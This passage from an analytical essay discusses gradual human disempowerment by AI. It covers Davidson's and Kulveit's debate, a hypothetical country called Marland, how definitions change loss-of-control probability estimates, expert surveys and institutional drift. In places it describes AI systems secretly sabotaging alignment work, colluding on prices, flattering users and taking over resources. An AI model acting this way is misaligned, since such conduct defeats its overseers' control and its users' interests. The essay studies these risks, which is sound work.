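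The other co-author finds it easy to imagine leaders losing power, because they might knowingly trade it away. A leader might agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which an AI system takes over the leader's domain and can do anything with it. Leaders who refused would have less power in the meantime and might not survive the competition, so even those who care about the distant future would feel pressure to accept.

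Davidson replied that this involves misalignment, since the leader could have handed over to an AI that represented the leader's interests. The co-author disagreed, arguing that circumstances can force a choice between short-term and long-term aims, and the leader chooses the short term. If the leader knowingly agreed to the terms, an AI that takes over in a hundred years is doing what it promised. What it does afterwards may match nobody's wishes, so the bargain could begin with an aligned AI and end with a misaligned one.

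Leaders may also fail to cooperate even when all of them would gain. The co-author mentions that there is often no obviously correct way to divide the benefits. Suppose a treaty between two countries is worth 10 billion a year in total, and each insists on 6 billion because it believes it is giving up more. The treaty fails, although an even split would leave both better off.

Truthful advice helps only if leaders listen to it. Another commenter asked why today's leaders so often appoint bad advisers, and pointed to examples Steve Byrnes has collected under the name "conservation of wisdom". Davidson thinks good advice would probably be enough to alert leaders to death or total ruin, but might not make it clear enough to them that the future will be much worse than it could have been.

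Marland is not one of the leading states. Suppose three foreign leaders could agree tomorrow to let people run public borrowing again, but prefer not to because the present arrangement suits them. Marland's minister would face the same interest bill, and her AI system would obey her just as promptly. But those leaders would still have the power to change the arrangement, so Marland would be a victim of human power concentration. Classifying the country correctly therefore requires looking at what happens outside it as well as inside.

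### How losses might add up

The second co-author complained that Davidson examines the economy in isolation, when the paper's main point is that losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. Davidson said he saw no reason why the three wouldn't reinforce each other to people's benefit instead. They serve people fairly well now, he argued, so money could protect culture and the state just as a lack of it could undermine them.

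Losses of human influence can reinforce each other without leading to complete disempowerment. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and the effects on culture and the state then cause a further loss half as large, or 5 points. If each later loss is also half the previous one, the total approaches 20 points. If each loss is instead 1.2 times the previous one, people lose 10 points, then 12, then 14.4, and so on until they have no influence left. Complete disempowerment therefore requires each loss to cause a larger one, and nobody has measured whether it would.

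The co-author also said that the process need not start with money, and that the most worrying version begins when the idea spreads that people should hand as much power as possible to AI as quickly as possible. Davidson agreed that ordinary economic competition would push culture this way even if people were still rich. But he thinks this does serious harm mainly when the AI receiving the power is misaligned, and he would rather call it "competitive pressure to hand off to misaligned AI".

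### Whether mild misalignment could last

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI systems are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. Such systems might give misleading answers or serve their users' interests poorly. If the systems were much more misaligned, the problem would be power-seeking AI, whereas he thinks people would stay in charge if they were much better aligned.

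However, he suspects that this middle level is unstable. People would lose influence over several years, and in that time they could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. Systems aligned enough to make progress would produce better-aligned successors, which would make further progress. Systems too misaligned to make progress might secretly sabotage the work, and people would again face power-seeking AI.

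In an intermediate case, a system could lack any motivation to solve alignment properly but do nothing to stop people from discovering how poor its work is. Davidson thinks people would probably notice, and might then either succeed in aligning the system or accidentally produce one that seeks power. He allows that the mild misalignment could also persist.

The second co-author expects it to persist because safety may be expensive. People could know how to align a system and still deploy a less aligned one because it performs better. The effect depends largely on whether the cost of alignment is one-time or recurring. Suppose two companies start at the same size and one grows by 20% a year. If the other gives up a tenth of its size once to align its systems and then grows just as fast, it remains at 90% of its rival's size. If it instead grows by only 18% every year, it falls to 60% of its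 rival's size after 30 years and 19% after a century. Davidson's feedback loop is more plausible if the cost is one-time, since a recurring cost would allow misaligned systems to win even after researchers had solved the technical problem.

### Davidson's case against himself

Davidson also tries to make the best case for the other side. In his story, about 20 companies in several blocs of countries develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt and sell it. Systems that partly pursue their own aims, without seeking power, give their users an advantage over people who avoid them. Customers find reasons to approve of this, and some adopt successionism, the view that AI should take humanity's place. Many prefer AI systems that play down the danger, and developers stop researching it because the results would embarrass them. A careful minority keeps its money invested but has to use the same systems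 to stay competitive. Eventually people receive a tiny benefit from their AI, while more than 99% of the resources go toward the systems' own aims.

His story also explains why the powerful don't prevent this. They number in the hundreds and distrust one another, and since they don't expect to die, they have less reason to act. They also can't verify one another's promises. Before one country's AI can trust another's, it has to inspect the other's training data and code, but the second country fears that the inspector will pass on its secrets, so the inspection can't happen until there is already some trust.

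This version relies on misaligned AI, so Davidson describes another in which alignment is solved. Companies know how to build truthful AI, but it sells badly. Customers prefer flattery, and governments prefer systems that justify what they are already doing. Companies tell themselves that their products are honest, until even their own staff have no truthful system to consult. A few people might still have one and keep their share of the world's wealth, but if that share is less than 1%, they can't do much about the rest.

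Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected and calls it coherent, but he thinks it is about a tenth as likely as either alternative. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Companies could also use honest systems internally, and their employees would have good reasons to want them.

The flattering AI obeys its users, so it is aligned in the first sense. It is also aligned to the company, since flattery increases sales. But the flattery harms the users who ask for it. Someone who thinks an aligned AI must serve its user's considered interests will call this AI misaligned and conclude that Davidson's original claim still holds. In Kulveit's more modest sense, the AI is aligned because its developers want and approve of the flattery, so the story is a counterexample to Davidson's claim.

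### Critch and Christiano

Critch and Christiano had a similar argument in 2021 about Critch's production web of automated companies. Critch blamed the process as a whole and argued that aligning each system to its owner would not be enough. Christiano replied that systems that really tried to help their owners would warn them where things were heading and help them coordinate. If people had such help and still ended up somewhere none of them wanted, he would suspect that the systems weren't aligned.

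Soon afterwards, Christiano published his own story, *Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story*, in which society slowly loses control to machines that do well on every measure people set for them. When Critch asked whether the whole collection of machines was misaligned or each one was, Christiano answered that each one was. Critch and Christiano could agree on almost every event and still disagree about where the failure lay.

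Christiano's view rests on an idea he calls strategy-stealing. An aligned AI could do for its owner whatever a misaligned AI of similar ability could do to gain influence, so people with aligned systems should be able to keep roughly the share of influence they start with. The idea works well for an owner who wants influence in general, but less well for Marland's shareholders. They want human managers in particular, and no strategy that a competitor uses will get them both human managers and customers.

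Inferring misalignment from an unhappy result is also risky. Suppose the clickbait company's chief executive tells her assistant not to bother her with long-term forecasts, and ten years later she regrets what the company has become. By respecting that wish, the assistant frustrated another. Marland's minister could ask for every forecast, understand all of them, and still fail to persuade other governments to sign a treaty. Given Christiano's argument, however, anyone who describes a purely structural case must explain why very good help with coordination would fail.

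### Whether a company or a state can be the misaligned agent

Another possible answer to Critch's question is that the misaligned agent could be the company. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are agents in their own right. In their account, an agent has goals and a picture of its surroundings, and can act on that picture to achieve its goals. Unlike a crowd at a bus stop, a well-organised company can meet these conditions.

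List and Pettit show why a company's decisions are not always just its members' decisions added together. For example, the freight company's three directors might agree that it should restore human managers if, and only if, it can afford them and customers would stay.

| | Can the company afford it? | Would customers stay? | Restore managers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
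| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but by majority vote they accept both conditions and reject what follows from them. To act consistently, the company has to let some of its votes override others. If it decides by its answers to the first two questions, it restores the managers, although two of its three directors think this is a mistake. A company can therefore make a decision that most of its directors reject, even when no machine is involved and nobody acts maliciously.

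Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, applies a similar view to AI. He treats states and companies, like people, as goal-oriented entities, and asks what would happen if everyone had a personal AI representative. Companies and states would presumably have representatives too, and could afford better ones. Someone who sues a large company today may face a better legal team, but can still sometimes outwit it, because the company also relies on human brains. Kulveit expects a cheap personal AI to lose to the most powerful one that money can buy.

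He also thinks companies would gain more from the change than people would. A company now spreads its thinking across many employees, who misunderstand each other and leave things out. AI systems that work for one company can share everything and pursue the same aims, whereas personal systems serve millions of people who want different things. Kulveit offers this as a bet and says researchers know little about how AI systems of unequal ability would bargain. He supports personal representatives but thinks people would also need a state that aims to empower its citizens.

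If companies are agents, Marland contains misaligned agents, because its freight companies pursue growth at the expense of self-government. Whether they are AI agents depends on how much of their decision-making AI does. A company that uses one program to set prices is plainly distinct from the program, but the distinction is harder to see when AI systems gather the company's information, set its priorities and carry out its decisions. Those who call Marland a loss of control could then say that people have lost control over an AI agent, the company itself. But the shareholders can still order the company to change course, and it obeys, so whether it is really obedient is as disputed as whether the freight system is.

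Group agency is a poor description of Marland as a whole, because the freight companies, newspapers and ministries have no common goals and no procedure for making joint decisions. Together they resemble traffic more than a company.

AI systems could, however, act together without anyone intending it. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) warn that individually aligned agents can drift into collusion, and that auditing them one at a time will miss this. If the pricing systems of two freight companies learned to keep prices high together, each might look obedient when tested alone, even though the result is illegal and neither owner asked for it. This would not be a purely structural case, because the systems would jointly be doing something their deployers had not chosen.

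### Sorting the scenarios

Most of these scenarios differ on two questions: whether the AI systems do what the organisations that deploy them want, and whether any group of people can still change course. In the answers below, "aligned" means aligned to the deploying organisation, as in Marland.

| Scenario | Do the systems do what deployers want? | Does a group of people keep power? | Category |
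|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's society that pursues measurable targets | No, they pursue stand-ins for it | No | Mild misalignment without power-seeking |
| Davidson's story in which AI takes more than 99% of resources | Only slightly | No | Mild misalignment without power-seeking |
| Owners live on capital while the state neglects everyone else | Yes | Yes | Human power concentration |
| A government's AI serves the president personally | Yes | Yes | Human power concentration |
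| Nobody sells truthful AI because flattery is more profitable | Yes | No, if leaders also lack it | Purely structural case |
| Marland | Yes | No, if neither owners nor foreign leaders could change course | Purely structural case |

A stricter meaning of "aligned" would move the last two rows into the first category, because the systems in both serve humanity badly. The systems in the middle two rows would also be misaligned with humanity, but a small group would still be in charge.

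A scenario can also change category over time. Marland's owners might begin with large dividends and real influence, then lose both over twenty years as competition forced them to reinvest more. An observer in the early years would call this power concentration in a small elite. Davidson would ask why that elite, with good advice and plenty of money, did nothing while it still could. Kulveit would answer that its members were already working for their companies.

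## How the definition changes the assessed likelihood

Estimating the probability of loss of control requires deciding which scenarios count. An assessor who counts only scenarios in which AI systems undermine human control will exclude Marland, while one who counts every way people could lose influence will include it. If the two agree on how likely each scenario is, the second estimate can't be lower than the first and may be several times higher.

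### Adding the routes together

Imagine 1,000 equally likely versions of the rest of this century. Active loss of control occurs in 40 of them and structural disempowerment in 120, including 20 in which both occur. The probability of active loss of control is then 4%, and that of structural disempowerment is 12%. Adding 40 and 120 counts the 20 shared futures twice, so the number with at least one of the two is 140, or 14%. If A stands for active loss of control and S for structural disempowerment, the general rule is:

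P(A or S) = P(A) + P(S) − P(A and S)

The likelihood of loss of control is P(A) under the narrow definition and P(A or S) under the broad one. The broad figure can't be lower than the narrow one, because the broad definition also includes every future with active loss of control.

An assessor who doesn't know how often A and S occur together can still set limits on the broad count. It would be 12% if all 40 futures with active loss of control were among the 120 with structural disempowerment, and 16% if none were. The broad count always lies between the larger of the two probabilities and their sum, and can't exceed 100%.

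The size of the overlap depends partly on how the assessor sorts the futures. A purely structural case can't be an AI takeover at the same time, but one can follow the other. Marland could be a purely structural case for twenty years before its borrowing system began to pursue aims of its own. An assessor who counts everything that happens before 2100 would count this future in both categories. An assessor who sorts futures by how they end would count it only as active loss of control, and could then add the two probabilities without double counting.

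### Two assessors

Suppose an assessor called Adele gave the figures above. She expects engineers to make most AI systems obedient but doubts that anyone will restrain competition.

A second assessor, Ben, agrees with Tom Davidson. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is "10X less likely than extreme power concentration or misalignment-caused catastrophe". He worries less partly because a gradual loss gives people time to understand the problem and respond. Davidson gives no absolute probabilities, so suppose Ben puts a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 10%, extreme human power concentration at 10% and the purely structural case at 1%. For simplicity, assume that these three categories don't overlap and that all of Ben's misalignment catastrophes involve active loss of control. Adele puts human power concentration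 at 5%, which doesn't overlap with her other categories.

| What the assessor counts | Adele | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Active loss of control | 4% | 10% |
| The above and structural disempowerment | 14% | 11% |
| The above and human power concentration | 19% | 21% |

Ben looks more worried than Adele in the first and third rows and less worried in the second, although neither has changed their forecasts.

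For Ben, it hardly matters whether Marland counts, because purely structural cases add only one percentage point. Human power concentration adds ten, so it matters much more whether "humanity loses control" includes a future in which a few hundred people keep control. A definition that requires AI systems to be outside anyone's control excludes that future, because those people control the systems. A phrase like "severe disempowerment of the human species" could be read either way.

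This result holds under some changes to Ben's numbers. Davidson may have meant that the structural case is a tenth as likely as the two alternatives together, which would make it 2% and the second row 12%. Some power concentration might end with misaligned AI overthrowing the people in charge. If four of Ben's ten percentage points were cases like that, power concentration would add only six, which is still several times what the structural case adds. But the estimate is a weak basis for an official assessment, because Davidson calls his notes "very rough" and wrote them after a couple of days with the paper.

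### Higher figures without new evidence

Suppose Adele publishes her narrow count of 4% this year. Over the next twelve months, several companies take decisions back from AI with little difficulty, so she lowers her estimate for structural disempowerment from 12% to 9%. She also switches to the broad definition, which makes her new figure 4 + 9 − 2, or 11%. Her published figure has almost tripled, even though she has become less worried and her broad count has fallen from 14% to 11%. If she published a separate figure for each kind of loss, readers could tell the change in her beliefs from the change in her definition.

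A broader category can also be less severe on average. Suppose Adele scores outcomes from 0 to 100 and gives futures with active loss of control, the narrow category, an average of 90 because many end in extinction. She gives futures with only structural disempowerment, which the broad category also includes, an average of 40. The broad category's average is then (40 × 90 + 100 × 40) ÷ 140, or about 54. Multiplying likelihood by average severity gives an expected harm of 3.6 points for the narrow category and 7.6 for the broad one. The broader definition roughly doubles expected harm, while making the outcome three and a half times as likely.

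The drop in average severity depends on Adele's values. Someone who thinks permanently losing self-government is as bad as extinction would give both kinds of future a 90, so the average would stay the same.

### Delegation within the narrow count

An assessor who doesn't count structural disempowerment as loss of control still has a reason to study delegation, because it may make active loss of control more likely. Even Davidson grants that competition can make misaligned AI "much harder to handle". A company will probably pause suspicious systems less often if it expects to lose customers by doing so.

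Suppose Adele thinks there is a 60% chance that societies delegate heavily to AI. She estimates a 6% chance of active loss of control if they do and a 1% chance if they don't. Her narrow count is therefore 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 1% = 4%. If governments prevented heavy delegation and nothing else changed, it would fall to 1%. Three-quarters of her narrow count thus depends on heavy delegation, even though that count excludes every purely structural case.

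The common cause also explains why she expects both to occur in 20 of every 1,000 futures. If the two were unrelated, both would occur in only about 5 of every 1,000 (4% of 12%).

Delegation could also reduce the danger, because AI systems that monitor AI agents may catch misbehaviour that no human would have had time to notice. Adele's 6% has to account for this benefit as well as the danger.

### Forecasts from 2026

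None of the surveys below asked about a purely structural case, but some came close. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks for the five years from late 2025. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers in later rounds. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. The last example matters here because it allows for a catastrophe in which nobody dies.

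One of the 24 risks, which come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, is the loss of human agency. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, reproduces the repository's definition, which covers both people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control and autonomy. Marland fits this definition, but so does a person who becomes helpless without a chatbot, or a misaligned system that takes decisions away from people.

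The experts also considered a future in which governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. On average, they still gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but only five exceeded 10%: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Two of the other risks, loss of human agency and AI systems pursuing unintended goals, therefore each lie between 5% and 10%. By the limits given earlier, the chance that at least one of these two causes a catastrophe is between 5% and 20%. The experts thought the centralisation of power was more likely than either to cause a catastrophe, which fits Ben's view better than Adele's.

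These figures can't replace Adele's or Ben's. Marland took twenty years to reach its present state, so an expert who thought this scenario likely could still give it a low probability over five years. A catastrophe from loss of human agency could also be a $100 billion loss that leaves people in charge. The probabilities on the list can't simply be added up either, because the categories overlap, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, and 24 risks of more than 5% each total more than 120%.

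The experts gave "competitive dynamics" a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if current practices continue. The description concerns AI developers and states that race one another and release unsafe systems, not the pressure on Marland's freight companies, though the label may suggest both.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) considers a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years, a threshold that excludes Marland. The institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) in May and June 2026. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI causes such a catastrophe.

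| By | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An expert who became certain that every country would end up like Marland, with everyone still alive, would have no reason to raise any of these figures.

The same survey shows that lowering the threshold for harm raises the assessed likelihood by including much milder events. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The estimate for the much deadlier catastrophe by the same year was 5%, even with rapid progress.

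Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert asked about political power gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. That outcome is much closer to human power concentration than to Marland's condition.

Kauk told language models in the prompt that the causes of a catastrophe can interact, but allowed them to name only one. Suppose a model predicts that competition will push companies into ceding control to an AI system that then seeks power. It has to choose between "AI race" and "rogue AI", so its answer can't show the overlap. The models named rogue AI in 88% of their answers, but that share is not a probability, because a model that attributed 51% of catastrophes mainly to rogue AI and 49% mainly to competition could name rogue AI every time.

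Estimates of the likelihood can depend as much on who is asked as on how the outcome is defined. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median member of an audience at Harvard put extinction or severe disempowerment from AI at 40% to 60% before the event began. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a very similar question in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, picked from ranges of probabilities instead of writing a number, and saw an added condition about "unimpeded" AI, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the wording.

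### What older surveys found

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of researchers that allows a comparison of wordings. Katja Grace and colleagues gave each participant one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
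| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last question received higher estimates than the first even though it is narrower, since a disaster caused by people failing to control advanced AI is also a disaster caused by AI advances. Different people saw each question, so no respondent contradicted themselves. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, and the 2022 survey produced the same two medians. Perhaps people find a disaster easier to imagine, and so more likely, when the question names a cause.

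Subtracting the narrow answer from the broad one does not show how much probability researchers give to structural disempowerment, because with these medians the result would be minus five points. Some researchers also may not have read the last question narrowly. A researcher who defines control as the ability to achieve goals could have included Marland under "inability to control".

Wording can have far larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of low-probability events. AI researchers may be less affected by wording, but a small difference between two surveys could still come from phrasing.

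*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, in April and May 2023. Over eight weeks the two groups read and debated, and they forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that left the world with fewer than a million people or an economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. They also forecast a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the world's population and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

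| Median forecast for 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics | Concerned figure divided by sceptics' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Wider set of bad outcomes | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |

Widening the category reduced the disagreement between the two groups from 167-fold to less than fivefold. The sceptics' median was higher than the other group's, at 4% against 2%, for one outcome in the wider set, a large drop in well-being because people misuse AI. The two groups seem to disagree most about whether AI will kill everyone. However, neither row would include Marland if its people remained comfortable. The wider set could include absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet their basic needs.

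The participants also gave the year by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Someone who sees a 50% chance of displacement by 2045 but only a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 must see at least a 30% chance of displacement by 2045 without such a catastrophe by 2100.

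That 30% might include Marland as well as much happier futures. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's project summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, asked whether displacement would include people deferring to AI advisers that truly served their interests. Some participants did not think displacement was necessarily bad. The answers therefore show when people expect AI to have most of the effect on what happens, but not whether they expect humans to be able to take decisions back.

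An earlier survey, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), came closer to splitting the total by scenario. In August 2020, the researchers approached 135 people working in AI safety and governance research, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and estimated the probability of each of five explanations, plus "other scenarios". The medians for the five explanations were between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%.

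The option closest to Marland was the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, although the AI systems in that scenario pursue the wrong goals. A researcher who thought an AI catastrophe 10% likely and assigned a tenth of that to this scenario would give it a probability of 1%. Purely structural cases could be among the "other scenarios", most of which nobody had described publicly.

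The median respondent gave 50% to the three scenarios with misaligned AI combined, which left half the probability for war, misuse and everything else. The researchers were very unsure of these answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Every scenario received at least 70% from someone. One respondent recalled not knowing whether to include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI could have prevented.

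### What the experts disagree about

The first *International AI Safety Report* stated in January 2025 that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". Some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. According to the same summary, the commonly discussed scenarios require AI systems to have capabilities that undermine human control and to use them. These are requirements for active loss of control, so the statement may not cover Marland, even though that edition also recognised passive loss of control.

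*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explicitly includes "passively ceding control" in its definition of loss of control. For the state of expert opinion, however, it relies on the international report, including a statement that AI at the time lacked the capabilities to pose the risk. That is a sensible point about systems that would have to deceive or outmanoeuvre people. Marland's borrowing system only had to borrow more cheaply than the officials, so a consensus that AI can't yet escape control gives little reassurance about people handing control over.

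Some of the reported disagreement could also come from the definition. Two experts who share all of Adele's beliefs would answer 4% and 14% if one used the narrow definition and the other the broad one. At least some experts have the broad category in mind. When *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent answered that people think it stems from rogue AI rather than "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". The statement that opinion varies greatly includes no estimate of how much of the variation comes from differing definitions. The second edition sets passive loss of control aside, which leaves less room for this confusion, but its account of expert disagreement covers only active loss of control.

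### What "weakly plausible" covers

Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible" based on scores for individual studies. Three of them independently scored each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. A single "insufficient" score made a study's evidence "speculative". Mostly cautionary scores made it "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the finding, and mostly reasonable scores made it "highly" plausible or implausible.

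Uuk and colleagues then rated each of the eight properties based on its studies. They rated six as weakly plausible, including strategic deception and reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how its trainers score it. They rated situational awareness, a system's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances, as weakly implausible. They rated autonomous replication as speculative because its two studies pointed in opposite directions. Their verdict on loss of control summarises these ratings but does not combine them into an estimate, because there is no validated model of how the properties work together.

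Because the ratings describe the evidence, risks with probabilities of 1% and 60% could both be rated weakly plausible. The verdict therefore can't serve as P(A) in the formula, and there is no way to calculate how much it would rise if it included passive loss of control. The verdict is also based on AI systems available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't account for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. That incident matters because no study in the review scored highly on whether its findings would hold in the real world.

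Someone would have to rate a different set of studies to extend the verdict to passive loss of control. The two endoscopy studies show how hard this would be. If a rater judged the Polish study to be weak evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI, and the Norwegian study to be weak evidence against it, the rules would classify loss of skill as "speculative". Even a "highly plausible" rating would establish only that people get worse at a task they delegate, not that the consequences of taking it back would be unacceptable.

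## Whether AI adds anything to ordinary institutional drift

Much of what happened to Marland has happened elsewhere without AI. Governments have backed down over the interest on their debt, and voters have elected new parties and got much the same budget. Political scientists study part of this pattern as institutional drift. Their work supports the objection that Marland shouldn't count as loss of control over AI because this kind of trouble existed before AI.

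### What drift is

Institutional drift occurs when an institution's formal rules stay the same but its effects change because its surroundings have changed. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, defines it as a change in how a policy operates or what it achieves, without a significant change in its structure. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, add that officials keep interpreting the rules as before, and that outcomes shift because nobody updates the rules.

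The US federal minimum wage is an example of institutional drift. It rose to $7.25 an hour in July 2009 and was still $7.25 in July 2024. Prices rose by about 46% in those fifteen years, so the wage lost nearly a third of its buying power, although Congress never voted to cut it.

Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen put more weight on neglect. *Beyond Continuity*, the book they edited in 2005, treats drift as one of several kinds of gradual institutional change. *Characterising institutional change* (2011), a short guide to these kinds, describes drift as what happens when existing arrangements become less effective because circumstances change and nobody actively maintains them.

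Neglect can be deliberate, as in Hacker's main example, ERISA, a 1974 law on workplace benefits. One clause, which almost nobody noticed at the time, exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Companies rushed to set up such plans, partly to avoid sharing risk with other firms. After that, they only had to stop Congress from revising the clause to keep the exemption. When the beneficiaries of drift defend it, the drift is closer to human power concentration than to structural disempowerment, which nobody aims for.

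Drift describes only part of the change in Marland. Its election law and shareholders' rights have stayed the same, but votes achieve less because competitors have automated. The borrowing system, however, runs public debt because the ministry decided it should and an official signed the order. Hacker calls this kind of open change "revision". Marland therefore combines many formal decisions inside organisations with drift in the institutions meant to keep those organisations in check.

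### The objection

The case for leaving Marland out has five steps:

1. People have long lived with markets, bureaucracies and corporations that no one fully steers.
2. The structural scenario continues this history, with the same institutions and the same competitive pressures.
3. A category that includes the scenario would therefore cover most of modern history.
4. It would also hide what is distinctive about misaligned AI, which is that the machine itself acts against people's intentions.
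5. Loss of control over AI should therefore exclude the scenario.

There is good evidence that people have long lived with institutions they cannot control. In September 2022, the British government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Interest rates on its debt jumped, and within a month a new finance minister had reversed almost all of the cuts. The new minister was in much the same position as Marland's, though no AI system was managing the British government's borrowing.

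Ordinary voters may have even less influence than finance ministers. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that, across 1,779 policy questions, majorities who disagreed with rich people or organised interests generally lost. But Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reported in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of these questions, and that each group got its way on about half of the rest. The loss of influence may therefore be smaller than the 2014 study suggests.

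In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner traced the fear of runaway technology through earlier political thought. He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. For example, a ministry might stop wanting any loan its software couldn't arrange. Winner didn't think machines needed wills of their own for this to happen.

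Two science fiction writers compared corporations with AI in 2017. Charles Stross called corporations very old, very slow AIs in his talk *Dude, You Broke the Future!* In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Ted Chiang argued that technology executives who fear a machine that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences are describing how their own companies behave. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's *Artificial Intelligence Is a Familiar-Looking Monster* (2023) makes a broader comparison, describing markets and state bureaucracies as vast, impersonal systems that people have lived among for centuries, and large language models as a newer system of the same kind. Farrell had earlier written about drift in *Layering and Drift* (2005), which used Hacker's work to warn the American left against assuming that programmes such as Social Security were safe.

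*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, supports the objection in another way. They expect AI to spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and to remain a tool people can control. They also expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work. If they are right, a country like Marland is unlikely to exist, so the question of what to call it is less pressing, though still unanswered.

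None of these writers makes the whole argument. Stross and Chiang wanted people to worry about corporations. Their comparison can even support including Marland, if a company that people cannot steer counts as an AI out of control.

Accepting the continuity can also make someone more worried. Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies, argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI could gradually corrode liberal democracy just by amplifying existing trends, with no malfunction and no malicious user. His main concern is the concentration of capital, so a few people would still be in charge in his scenario.

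### Bargaining power

Kulveit and colleagues give the main reply to the claim that the structural scenario merely continues this history. They argue that older institutions needed people, which gave people some bargaining power, and that AI could remove that need.

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they depended on their citizens. A state that wanted a motivated army and an educated workforce had reasons to extend political rights and pay for schools. They think this helped even under autocracy, and that investment in education contributed to South Korea and Taiwan becoming democracies about two generations later.

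Institutions still depend heavily on human labour. According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century. Butterick reports that in 2023 the federal government got 48% of its revenue from income taxes and another 36% from payroll taxes. Earlier machines did not end this dependence, because a loom or a calculator replaced people in a narrow task and those people moved to other tasks. AI might compete with people in nearly all cognitive work at once.

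Losing bargaining power could make a sudden difference. For example, suppose Marland produces 1,000 billion a year, and its people demand a reform that would cost the government and its allied firms 20 billion. They strike for a tenth of the year, and output falls by what they would have produced in that time.

| People's share of output | Cost of the strike | Cost of the reform | Cheaper choice |
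|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 billion | 20 billion | Give in |
| 30% | 30 billion | 20 billion | Give in |
| 15% | 15 billion | 20 billion | Wait for the strike to end |

The people's share falls gradually, but the outcome changes only when it drops below 20%. In practice the threshold could be much lower, because a few workers in key positions can stop everyone else's work.

Gradual change can therefore have a radical result, which is why Thelen (2009), in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, separates the speed of a change from its result. Her main case is Germany's vocational training system. An authoritarian government created its core in 1897, partly to weaken the labour movement, but many small changes turned the system into a foundation of cooperation between employers and unions. An observer looking only for sudden breaks would have missed this. Streeck and Thelen,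 in their *Introduction* to *Beyond Continuity*, complain that researchers often make this mistake by treating every change as a minor adjustment that keeps the existing system going. The objection to including Marland shows that the process is familiar, but inferring from this that the result will be familiar too risks the same mistake.

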